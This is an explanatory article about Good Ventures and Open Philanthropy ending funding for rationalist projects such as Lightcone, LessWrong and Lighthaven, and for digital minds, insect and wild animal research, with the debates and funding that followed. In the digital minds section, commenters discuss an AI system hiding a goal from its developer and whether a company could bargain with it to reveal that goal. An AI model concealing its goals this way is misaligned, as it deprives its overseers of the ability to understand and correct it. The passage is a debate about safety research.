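The same disagreement came up again when the podcast was released in 2025. One commenter objected that it reduced Moskovitz's position to a concern about his reputation, a description he had repeatedly called an oversimplification. Habryka replied that particular misreadings had frustrated Moskovitz, but that he had confirmed the main points. Another commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz broke with the rationalists mainly for moral reasons, because he did not want to support racism even indirectly. Moskovitz did not put it that way in the 2024 discussion, but this explanation fits his remark about the platform better than a fear of bad press does.

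Evidence that a project is unlikely to cause a scandal could persuade a donor who fears scandals, but not one who has no time to read the evidence or who would be ashamed of the project even if nobody else noticed.

### A blacklist or "broad strokes"

Habryka also objected that the announcement described the policy as leaving sub-causes, which suggests a decision about subjects. He thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared its aims. His main example was his own organisation, which could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, the field Moskovitz most wanted to support.

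An organisation might spend 90 percent of its budget on training AI safety researchers and 10 percent on a conference about shrimp welfare. A funder that has only left shrimp welfare can still pay for the training, but one that has blacklisted organisations linked to shrimp welfare would stop funding the training too. Habryka later wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had told him the policy was closer to a blacklist, with occasional exceptions when the disfavoured work was a small part of what a group did. He also said that other organisations had received strong hints that they could lose all their funding if they started work in one of these areas.

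Habryka's evidence is specific, but most of it comes from private conversations, and he is not neutral. He lost money through the decision, and he told Moskovitz in the same discussion that he thought the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world. On this point, though, Moskovitz largely accepted his description. Moskovitz at first took the remark about a blacklist as an accusation of lying, which Habryka said he had not intended. Moskovitz then wrote that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to deal with the areas that were causing problems, because he could not know all of his grantees. Habryka found this a reasonable summary. He still thought the announcement should have been clearer, but would not have called it a lie.

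Moskovitz wrote that he had first tried a more precise approach, taking a "scalpel" to the problem, but that he could not tell well enough from his first impressions of a grant how it would turn out. Habryka suggested that Moskovitz could leave the judgement to Open Philanthropy, or examine the work himself if he had time. Moskovitz answered that time was "precisely the problem", and that he had disagreed with particular outcomes too often to trust people by default. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either".

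Suppose a donor makes 20 grants to groups with similar connections, and 19 go well but one pays for an event that the donor finds repellent. If nobody can predict which grant that will be, more careful selection won't help, and the donor must fund all 20 or none. Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving would favour funding all 20 unless the bad one did enormous harm. Moskovitz knowingly chose differently. He wrote that he preferred to leave potential value on the table and did not want to be responsible for the rationalist community any longer "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

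The weak point in this argument is the assumption that nobody can predict the outcomes. Moskovitz may have been unable to do so from a short description, but someone who knew the groups well might have done better. He could also have attached conditions to the grants, such as paying for a research programme but not for events. However, someone has to enforce conditions, and keeping money in an account that Real Justice PAC could not spend in California had probably done little for his reputation there. Habryka's broader complaint was that excluding a whole community because of a disagreement about how it should work is extreme, and rare even among other philanthropists. Moskovitz thought that rationalists who wanted to act freely should find funders who shared their ideals.

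"Blacklist" seems a fair word for a rule that excludes a group's AI safety work because of the community the group belongs to, but not for a decision to stop funding insect welfare, which is an ordinary choice between causes. The announcement described only choices between causes, so grantees who had lost funding because of their community had good reason to feel that it did not describe what had happened to them.

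A rule about associations can also affect people who never apply for funding. If researchers don't know where the limits are, they may avoid a colleague, a conference or a question that might cost them money later. Habryka told Moskovitz that he already saw this chilling effect. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's account more than his own impressions, since he did not work in Open Philanthropy's office, and he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. But his wish to be less legible worked against that aim, because people who don't know where a limit is tend to stay further away from it.

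### Grants that had to be obviously low-risk

By April 2025, Habryka had a more detailed theory, which he set out in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He thought Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. From then on, according to Habryka, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not communicate with Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions.

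Suppose a staff member knows an applicant well and puts the chance of an embarrassing story at 1 percent. A donor who sees only a one-line description might guess 10 percent. An hour's conversation could bring the estimates together, but the staff member can't get an hour for every small grant. The donor's guess therefore decides the outcome, and a staff member who can predict it won't propose the grant. The project is dropped without a formal refusal, and the donor never learns that it existed.

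Such a filter would most disadvantage unfamiliar work. A new group with an odd name and an unusual theory needs a long explanation that a university laboratory with a well-known director does not, so the two could get different funding decisions even if they carried the same real risk.

Still, a filter that rejects grants that don't look safe at first sight has some merit. Journalists and politicians, like the donor, don't spend an hour with a grantee's best advocate, so the donor's first impression may predict theirs better than an expert's considered view does. Wytham Abbey, for example, would have failed the filter, even though people who knew the project could explain why a manor house made sense. The filter works badly when the donor's first impression differs from the public's, or when the public will never hear of the project.

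Statements by Berger and Moskovitz support Habryka's account. Berger had said that grants which might draw on Good Ventures' attention would face a higher bar, and Moskovitz that he had no time to evaluate everyone. Good Ventures' very high approval rate is also consistent with his account. Berger's description of Tuna and Moskovitz as more engaged than before fits less well, because their engagement might have given staff more chances to make their case. But regular meetings with the chief executive don't help a programme officer with one odd application. Habryka could also overstate the limits. He wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, as Tremlett's discussion records, and later explained that he did not mean explicitly bipartisan work.

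Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton called their episode "pretty one sided", and wrote that nobody involved, Habryka included, was happy about that. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end. A member of its team for global catastrophic risks also replied on the forum to what they saw as growing misconceptions about its AI grants. This person wrote that the team had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that it turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across for a wide variety of reasons, so people could not infer the reason from a refusal alone.

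That is a reasonable warning against assuming that every rejection is about reputation, but it does not answer Habryka's claim about staff and exceptions. And if people in a field can't learn anything from a refusal, they will guess at the reasons for it. Habryka's claim is best treated as a plausible account from a well-connected critic, and its strongest support is Berger's remark about the higher bar.

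### The update of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced under his original post that Good Ventures had changed its position on some of the areas. It was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which of its teams would handle this work or whether to invite applications from the public. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, but for now it would judge these case by case.

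Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. He hoped to develop clearer limits over time and to share more once he had them. He also played down the change's practical importance, saying that Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. An appeal for new donors that Open Philanthropy published the same month still gave some conservative groups as an example of what might not suit Good Ventures.

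The update's case-by-case rule gave staff the kind of exception that Habryka had said they could rarely argue for. It also took up attention, which Moskovitz had said he lacked. Perhaps he had more time after the 2024 election, or perhaps there were few enough cases to manage. The phrase "a wider range" suggests that Good Ventures had already been open to some right-of-centre work, but a narrower range of it.

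Berger did not mention insects, wild animals, human genetic engineering or the rationalist community. Moskovitz had given digital minds as an example of a subject that could mislead the public about AI, and that area reopened to funding within 16 months. Moskovitz had objected to the rationalist community because of what he felt responsible for, so a better public mood would not remove his objection.

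## Lightcone Infrastructure and other rationalist projects

The October 2025 update did not help the rationalist community, and Lightcone Infrastructure has described the consequences in more detail than any other organisation. Its case is unusually informative because a grantmaker who had worked on its grants later publicly explained what he thought of them.

### What Lightcone runs

Lightcone is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its oldest project is LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Lightcone Infrastructure credits Habryka's team with reviving the site and building up the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Habryka has written that in 2017 it was nearly impossible to learn this field from public material, and that by 2020 a newcomer could learn it in 20 to 30 hours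 of reading.

Lightcone's most expensive project is Lighthaven, a former hotel in downtown Berkeley that is now a campus of about 30,000 square feet. Lightcone rents it out for conferences and training programmes and also holds its own events there. The team also builds websites for other groups, including one for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *AI 2027* drew more than nine million views, and the US vice president read it.

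People outside Lightcone's staff do most of the writing on LessWrong and most of the speaking at Lighthaven. A funder of a research group can read the group's papers and decide whether to be associated with them, but Lightcone's funders are paying for a forum and meeting rooms, and nobody can review in advance what thousands of users and dozens of clients will say there.

### From $4.5 million to an exit grant

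In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone worth $4.5 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes the money as general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit, and mentions LessWrong and a shared office that Lightcone ran at the time.

The next two grants totalled $2.96 million, also over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, while $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Funders use exit grants to give an organisation time to find other funding. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the award to October 2023, eight months before the foundation announced that it was leaving some areas.

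So Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from part of Lightcone well before June 2024. Neither page explains the split. It could be an example of the "scalpel" that Moskovitz said he had tried first, separating the forum from (presumably) Lighthaven. It also happened while Habryka thinks Moskovitz was becoming more worried about his reputation. But Open Philanthropy also had financial reasons to be wary of Lighthaven in 2023. Renovating it cost $7 million to $8 million, partly because the buildings had much more water and mould damage than Habryka expected. Open Philanthropy had also raised its standard for grants after its expected funding fell, so the exit grant alone is weak evidence of a reputational motive.

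The second step is harder to explain by cost. In June 2024, Good Ventures' withdrawal also ruled out renewed funding for LessWrong, which Open Philanthropy had chosen to keep supporting only eight months earlier.

### What the grantmaker thought

Habryka says that the Coefficient Giving staff who evaluate Lightcone think it is probably still highly cost-effective, but can't recommend grants to it "due to political/reputational constraints of their funders". His main source is Eli Rose, who works on Coefficient Giving's programme for bringing people and knowledge into work on global catastrophic risks and worked on several of the earlier grants.

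Commenting publicly on Lightcone's appeal for donations in late 2024, Rose said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for his team's goals and would probably remain so at least into the medium term. He thought readers who shared Lightcone's aims and approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation. He added that he felt no personal debt to LessWrong and had never felt much at home there, which makes his praise more persuasive than most testimonials Lightcone has collected.

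Much of his evidence came from two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy scored each organisation by weighting the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then divided the organisation's cost by its score. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run summer programme, cost less, at $9.

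The second survey did not include cost figures. When respondents picked their four most important influences from a long list, about 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 40 chose LessWrong (excluding Yudkowsky's own writing) and 15 chose Lightcone's other work. Lightcone was spending about $2.3 million a year in that period and 80,000 Hours about $6 million, so respondents chose the two organizations' work roughly equally often per dollar spent. Habryka made this calculation himself and called it an abuse of the numbers.

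Rose also listed limits of the surveys. They largely miss any harm, because Open Philanthropy invited people who had ended up doing work it admired to take them. They measure past influence, not the effect of more funding. Users write most of LessWrong, so the site might remain nearly as useful on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that the returns on extra money fell perhaps three to ten times more steeply at Lightcone than at many other grantees, but warned that he had more or less made up the figure.

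His most important qualification was that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or by how much, because Good Ventures left the area. He wrote that he was not sure what it would have decided, and that he had no strong view of Lightcone's projects other than the two forums. His comment therefore supports Habryka's main point, that a donor's limits ended the process before anyone reached a verdict on the work. It does not show that Lightcone would have got the money, and it offers little evidence about Lighthaven, where much of the association risk lies.

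The work that Coefficient Giving still funds also supports Habryka's account. Manifund lists an open call for field-building projects, with examples that include events, coworking spaces and online infrastructure, all of which Lightcone provides. If staff can recommend grants for other online forums and venues but not for Lightcone's, the type of work isn't the obstacle.

### Replacing the money

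Open Philanthropy's support came to $2.25 million a year at the 2022 rate. Lightcone needed about $2 million in donations for 2026.

Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations in 2025. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million from clients, so donations covered the remaining $400,000. LessWrong and the other projects used about $1.7 million. The other $1 million went to an interest payment from the previous year that Lightcone had put off because it could not afford it.

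When Habryka began raising money for 2026, Lightcone had less than a month of funds in the bank. If it could not raise $1.4 million, he expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven. He would make sure LessWrong's existing content ended up somewhere sensible, but he did not expect to want to run the site on a much smaller budget. With $1.4 million, Lightcone could survive by mortgaging a neighbouring property. With $2 million it could carry on as before, and Habryka hoped for $3 million.

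By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million goal, about $57,000 more than the $1.4 million Lightcone needed to survive. The true total may be higher, since large donors often give shares or cryptocurrency by other routes. For several months it was unclear whether the field's main public forum would raise the $1.4 million, which is less than 0.25% of what Good Ventures gave in 2025.

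The largest institutional replacement was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.311 million for Lightcone, $500,000 of which depended on other people's donations. Lightcone can't simply ask the fund for more. Habryka estimates that about half of its evaluators have had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with the staff. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, had also helped Lightcone pay a $1.7 million settlement to the FTX estate. To recover part of that money, he is paying only half of what the evaluators recommend until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million.

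The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, also gave to Lightcone in 2025. Habryka did not expect it to give again, because he thought its incoming leaders would be much more averse to being associated with Lightcone. If he is right, the problem extends beyond the one donor that withdrew, and Lightcone has to persuade each new funder that the association is worthwhile.

Lightcone was left to raise money from individuals. Habryka's appeal to them was almost 15,000 words long, and donations ranged from a few dollars to $100,000. One LessWrong reader thought the community should probably keep Lightcone running but also start planning a good AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. Such a forum might well get a grant, but it would need to attract the same writers while avoiding the associations that had made LessWrong unacceptable, which would be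 difficult because many of those associations are with the writers.

### Manifest 2024

The best-known example of the risk at Lighthaven is Manifest, a conference about prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the prices give rough estimates of probability. Manifold, a company that runs a prediction market, held the 2024 conference at Lighthaven from 7 to 9 June. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifold and also runs Manifund, was one of the organisers.

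On 16 June, the Guardian reported that Lighthaven had hosted events featuring people linked to scientific racism, with Manifest as its main example. It named speakers including Richard Hanania, a political writer who had contributed to white nationalist websites under a pseudonym in the early 2010s and has since disavowed those views, and Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who had published the paper *Defending Eugenics*. The article also connected the campus to Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's administrators were demanding the return of almost $5 million, which they alleged had helped to pay for the property. Lightcone's mortgage came from Tallinn, but Lightcone had received money from FTX, and it later settled the administrators' claim.

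Chen replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the guests and sessions were uncontroversial, and that the organisers had invited people for their interest in forecasting or because they expected them to be good company, not for their views on race. An anonymous attendee wrote on the same forum that race and eugenics came up often enough to make the conference uncomfortable. Both accounts could be accurate, since these topics could have come up in informal conversations even if most of the scheduled talks were about forecasting.

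Manifest was neither an AI safety conference nor an effective altruist one, and its organisers were Lighthaven's customers. Good Ventures was connected to it through the venue. According to Habryka, about $3 million of the renovation money came mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Lighthaven's pricing could also pass some of a donor's money on to the events. For many groups it already knew, Lightcone set the price halfway between the extra cost of hosting and the most the organiser would pay. If an event cost Lightcone $50,000 to host and was worth $150,000 to the organiser, the price would be $100,000, and the organiser would come out $50,000 ahead. Lightcone could afford to charge less than the organiser would pay because donors covered the venue's losses.

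Moskovitz said he did not want to discover that he had paid for the platform of somebody he loathed. Lighthaven, which he had partly paid for, fitted that description, whether or not he had Manifest in mind.

Good Ventures' announcement appeared two days before the Guardian's article, and the exit grant was made even earlier, so the dates don't support the idea that the article embarrassed the donor into pulling out. Hanania had also spoken at the first Manifest, held at the same venue in September 2023, so people who followed the community knew about the issue long before the press covered it. The article is better evidence that Moskovitz correctly foresaw a risk than that he was reacting to one.

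### A disclaimer and a complaint about AI companies

Like Moskovitz, three political writers who hired Lightcone wanted some distance from it. In October 2025, they published *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections by moderating some of its positions. Lightcone built the report's website in a week. When Habryka described the project in his appeal for donations, he included, at the writers' request, a statement that they had hired Lightcone only because they thought it was best placed to build an excellent website quickly, and that they did not endorse its other activities or its philosophical views.

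A client who buys a website has a much weaker link to Lightcone than a donor who pays its general costs, so the request suggests that people in Democratic politics think the association could do them real harm. In practice, the harm can be small. The writers hired Lightcone anyway, and almost every major American news outlet covered their report. *AI 2027* reached a Republican vice president with Lightcone's design work visible throughout. A donor who had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before was more bothered by the client's behaviour than by Lightcone's reputation. He noticed that the report's website thanked a long list of people but not the team that had built it, and he thought it was fragile for Lightcone to put so much effort into helping allies who would not publicly acknowledge it. He decided not to give again, mainly because he was unenthusiastic about the new projects.

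Other donors objected to different guests. Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who had donated to Lightcone, asked Habryka about this in 2025. By Samin's account, Habryka said he would be fine with AI companies renting the venue to recruit people to make AI more capable, though perhaps at a higher price, as a kind of tax. Samin believed such work could kill everyone. He wrote that friends of his regretted their donations when they heard of the policy, because they had thought they were supporting a place dedicated to humanity's long-term future, not a business that served anyone who paid. Forum readers gave his post a negative score, though they mainly complained that a separate accusation in it was too vague to assess.

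Samin and Moskovitz would probably disagree about which guests are objectionable, but their reasoning is very similar. Each helped pay for a space and then felt responsible for whom it served. A stricter guest list might have kept one of them as a donor without satisfying the other. If Lighthaven turned away everyone whom any donor objected to, it would have fewer clients and need more money from donors.

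### The argument over decoupling

Lightcone's openness to disputed speakers follows from the norm of decoupling, which Moskovitz blamed for making room for people he could not stand. Defenders of the norm usually argue that a claim about prediction markets is true or false regardless of who makes it. Moskovitz can accept that and still decline to fund a conference, because he objected to what his money supported.

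The strongest argument for his position is that inviting a speaker not only exposes their ideas to scrutiny but also gives them an audience and some standing, and affects who else attends. Suppose 50 people are unwelcome at almost every conference because of their views, and one venue disregards those views. Many of the 50 will go to that venue, so its neutral policy will produce an unrepresentative crowd. Some of the people those speakers disparage will then stay away, and the venue will lose their ideas without having excluded them. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, made much the same point in 2017, when he warned that a community founded on a promise never to hunt witches would attract a few principled civil libertarians and a very large number of witches.

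The invitation can also harm people who had no part in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead the *AI 2027* project, raised this concern while explaining why he and his wife had just given Lightcone $10,000. He thought the most important influence on humanity's future might be whether powerful people take the risk of losing control of AI seriously at the critical moment, and that this might depend on who had come to represent the idea. If they associate it with "nerdy weirdos" and not with esteemed professors, he wrote, that could outweigh all the good Lightcone had done, and it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed. He did not think this was the most likely outcome, and he says he owes LessWrong a great deal, but his objection is more serious than embarrassment.

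Rationalists, however, can point out that the risk of an AI catastrophe was itself a disreputable idea when LessWrong began discussing it. A funder who had judged the site by its users in 2010 would have found amateurs, people who wanted their heads frozen after death, and hardly any professors. Habryka lists other subjects that the site took up early, including deep learning, the failure of many published psychology findings to replicate, and the COVID-19 pandemic. He also lists its mistakes, which include dismissing neural networks as unpromising and assuming that politics could be ignored. The record is mixed, but it includes several important ideas that a respectable forum would probably have discussed later or not at all.

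Guilt by association also has no obvious stopping point. Hanania spoke at Manifest, Manifest rented Lighthaven, Lightcone owns Lighthaven and also runs the Alignment Forum, and a graduate student posts a proof there. At some point the connection becomes meaningless, but people will disagree about where, and a cautious person will draw the line early. People who expect to be judged this way may also hide what they think, which makes it harder to find out who holds ugly views and to argue with them.

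The two sides agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Few critics of Manifest would object to someone reading Hanania's writing on forecasting, and few rationalists think a donor must fund every speaker whose argument deserves an answer. They disagree about whether taking ideas seriously requires hosting the people who hold them. Rationalists have a reasonable case that it sometimes does, because people change their minds more readily in conversation than when reading. The case is weaker for most of the disputed guests at Manifest, because the organisers could have used the guests' ideas about prediction markets without inviting them to speak, and the conference had plenty of other speakers.

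Moskovitz's objection applies most strongly to a speaker's slot at Lighthaven, less to LessWrong, and very little to a technical post on the Alignment Forum. Unlike the October 2023 grants, the June 2024 decision did not reflect this difference. One reader who valued Lighthaven far more than LessWrong wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations so that donors could choose between them. A split might have made it easier for Good Ventures to keep funding the forum, although the same people would still have run it.

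### Habryka's list of people who could not get funding

In 2024, Habryka argued on LessWrong that the exclusions went far beyond his own organisation. He wrote that he could hardly think of an organisation he had been excited about that Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund, or of anyone he would credit with shaping AI safety or rationality who could still get its money. He named about ten organisations and more than a dozen people, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He presented this as speculation. He was confident of the broad trends, but said he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects where people have no reason to hide what they are doing.

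Habryka narrowed the claim in the discussion that followed. He explained that by "unable to get funding" he meant funding for the work these people themselves thought most important, since many of them could get a grant by agreeing to do something else. He accepted that the researcher Carl Shulman could probably get funding, and so was at least one counterexample. He said that the Alignment Research Center, which was on his list, had been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of personal ties between the two organisations, and he guessed that it could otherwise have had a grant. He added that Open Philanthropy had fairly recently funded two other groups he considered good, FAR.AI and AI Impacts, but he doubted that either could count on more money.

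Another commenter argued that most people would be missing from Open Philanthropy's list of grantees whatever their reputation, because it had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety and made few grants there. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy still spent around $50 million a year on technical work and much more on training and policy, but he agreed that people often overlooked how small the technical programme was.

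Some of his guesses can be checked against later grants. Grants from before 2024 don't help much, because Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, in 2022.

| Person or group | Habryka's guess in 2024 | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory | Probably could not get funding, though he was quite uncertain | Coefficient Giving announced a grant of more than $70 million over two years in September 2026 |
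| FAR.AI, a research and field-building group | Had funding, but might not get more for its shared office | Coefficient Giving was a main supporter among funders who committed over $30 million in 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher | Could not get funding | He was on Open Philanthropy's own staff at the time |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford | Could not get funding | It had closed in April 2024 |
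| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded | Could not get funding | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million in 2025 |
| FABRIC, which runs rationality camps for teenagers | Could not get funding | Its European camp had a $4.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022; the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $85,000 for FABRIC in 2025 |
| John Wentworth, an independent researcher | He would be very surprised if Wentworth could | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 in 2025 |

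The details on Redwood come from Manifund, and those on FAR.AI come from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Both are evidence against Habryka's view, although a grant in 2026 doesn't prove that Redwood could have gotten one in 2024. FAR.AI's announcement also doesn't say that any of the money was for its office, which was the part he doubted.

The last three rows are consistent with his guesses but don't confirm them. A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows that a group found another donor, but Open Philanthropy may not have turned the group away. In the same 2025 round, the fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, which Coefficient Giving also supported. FABRIC is the most suggestive case because the sums are so different, but the 2022 grant came before FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy expected to have much more to spend.

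The checks suggest that Habryka was too pessimistic about research laboratories and closer to the truth about groups that mainly build or teach the rationalist community. Good Ventures' own decision would produce that pattern. The checks give much less support to his larger theory that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might say something strange or controversial. Wentworth's case also suggests that the problem is not limited to one funder. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a newer recommendation to him over public statements that it found objectionable.

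### Moskovitz's money on Lightcone's platform

In July 2026, two years after Lightcone lost access to Moskovitz's money, Habryka announced a Lightcone platform through which several donors can fund projects together. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists Moskovitz as a tentative funder for about $5 million in the first round, and for $10 million over the first year if that round goes well.

Applicants describe their projects, and evaluators whom Habryka recruits rank the ones they would fund. Donors then decide how much to trust each evaluator. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. The money is not a grant to Lightcone, which charges a 3 percent fee. Evaluators receive another 2 percent of whatever they direct. On $5 million, Lightcone would receive at most $150,000, because large donors pay a lower rate.

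The design addresses Moskovitz's complaint that he lacked the time to check grants and did not trust other people to choose them for him. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, which Chen recorded shortly before the launch, Habryka's main selling point was that donors see exactly which projects would get their money before committing any, and can give less or withdraw if the list looks bad. He mentioned Moskovitz as the kind of person he had in mind. This requires much less trust than giving an organisation $2 million a year and learning afterwards who has rented its rooms.

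By November 2026 the first round had grown to about $45 million, according to Manifund, and Lightcone's site named Moskovitz among the funders. A 3 percent fee on that total would be $1.35 million, almost what Lightcone had needed to survive the year. Lightcone will receive less because it agreed to waive its fees for at least one funder and give discounts to the largest. But the platform could cover much of the gap Open Philanthropy left, and Moskovitz would be contributing as a customer.

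It does less for Moskovitz's other worry, about what people will hold him responsible for. No donor on the platform can veto another's grants. On 1 November 2026, Manifold, the company behind Manifest, said that the platform's funders had "decided to collectively grant" it $275,000. Moskovitz was free to leave Manifold out of his own share, but readers can't tell from the announcement whether he did.

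## Digital minds, insects and wild animals

Lightcone probably lost Good Ventures' money because of the people it brings together, whereas researchers on digital minds, farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals lost access to it in June 2024 because of the subjects they study. The researchers' cases are a better test of the hope that other donors would step in, because a new donor only had to care about the subject, not accept a disputed guest list.

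Researchers study whether farmed insects and shrimp can suffer and how farms could treat them better. Wild animal welfare researchers study what life is like for individual animals in the wild and how people could safely improve it. They may care more about common rats that die slowly from poison than about the rare species conservationists tend to focus on.

### Conscious machines and the public image of AI risk

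In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's announcement, Moskovitz said he saw digital minds as "within the circle of moral concern" and had not meant to argue against studying them. He worried about what the research would lead people to believe about AI safety, a concern he had illustrated with the *Terminator* films. A politician who hears that AI safety donors also fund research on machine consciousness might conclude that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, and dismiss both kinds of work.

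He also thought the research needed little money at that stage. He hoped another funder would take on the "intellectual and comms work" as well as the cost, since Good Ventures was already fully occupied with AI safety. So he was mainly trying to avoid the effort of explaining the research, and the damage if the explanation failed.

Habryka replied that a community had seriously lost its way if it did not ask whether the minds it aimed to control had moral value. He also thought the answer would affect technical decisions, particularly in AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. He would be very surprised if the subject damaged anyone's reputation, because intelligent people would understand why someone might want to study it.

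Another commenter gave an example of the practical value of digital minds research. Suppose a company suspects its AI system is hiding a goal. The company could offer to set aside money for whatever the system wants if it reveals the goal and helps prevent other systems from taking control. To make a sensible offer, the company would need to know whether the system has preferences and what they are, which digital minds researchers also want to know. The commenter suggested that a foundation run by people who take promises very seriously could hold the money, so the system would not need legal rights.

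A sceptic answered that the system would suspect a trick, since developers who learned about a hidden goal would want to train it away. He thought deceiving a system about such an offer would be much easier than making an honest one that it believed. This is a serious problem for a one-off offer. A company with a long public record of keeping promises to its systems might do better, but it would have to start building that record before it needed to rely on it.

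The commenters also disagreed about timing. One thought that most of these questions could wait for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), because it would help answer them. Someone replied that people could have made the same argument for postponing questions about farm animals until factory farming had made meat cheap, and that factory farming is now hard to reverse. Another said that "later" might mean two years into a period of very rapid change, with vast numbers of digital minds already running. Waiting makes sense for questions that only take cleverness to answer, but it makes less sense for decisions that laws and business habits could settle in the meantime.

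Some evidence suggested that outsiders find the spending strange. One commenter agreed that the moral question mattered, but reported that even highly educated friends outside the movement were baffled by the idea of paying for research on the welfare of future AI systems, and that many flatly opposed it. The commenter could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley who put imaginary robots ahead of millions of beings suffering now. A few conversations with friends are weak evidence, as the commenter admitted, but they suggest a different problem from the one Moskovitz described. Good communication could correct the belief that AI risk depends on consciousness, but it would do less to persuade people who understand the research and think it is a waste of money.

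Finding another donor would not necessarily help with either problem. One commenter expected other funders to be less careful than Good Ventures about the movement's image, and less interested in protecting AI safety from a backlash. The commenter argued that the movement could have more independent donors or tighter control over its public image, but probably not both. Moskovitz replied that spreading grants across funders reduces some of the risks some of the time.

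### Who paid for digital minds research

Good Ventures had treated digital minds as a possible new area, so the field lost few existing grants, but it lost the large donor most likely to fund its growth.

At first, much of the money came from individuals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, wrote in late 2024 that one donor had paid it to build a model to estimate how likely an AI system is to be conscious. It was also looking for $60,000 for a survey of American attitudes to AI sentience, and $20,000 for a report on whether training an AI system raises greater welfare concerns than using it. At these prices, one wealthy person could fund a noticeable share of the field's research.

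A larger source of funding appeared in May 2025, 11 months after Good Ventures' announcement. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a funding consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund, a foundation financed by the billionaire Jed McCaleb. The three funders offered money for applied projects, people moving into the field, and research fellowships with one to two years' salary. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* called this the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

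The Navigation Fund, one of the three sponsors, has since transferred its part of the work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience, so digital sentience is closer to its main interests than to the Navigation Fund's.

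Longview Philanthropy opened a second call, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), with a deadline of 24 July. It asked for more work on what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, which researchers had neglected in favour of whether it is conscious at all. It also asked for work on trade between people and AI systems, because AI agents were acting more independently than a year earlier. This topic was close to the deals that commenters had argued about in 2024.

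Open Philanthropy announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures was willing to fund digital minds research again. There is less evidence of how much money followed. At the end of that year, the Digital Minds Newsletter reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such grants. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025), published seven weeks after the announcement, mentions Rethink's projects for Open Philanthropy on global health, farmed animals and public attitudes to AI, but none on digital minds. Open Philanthropy typically takes longer than seven weeks to make a grant, so this is little evidence about funding in 2026.

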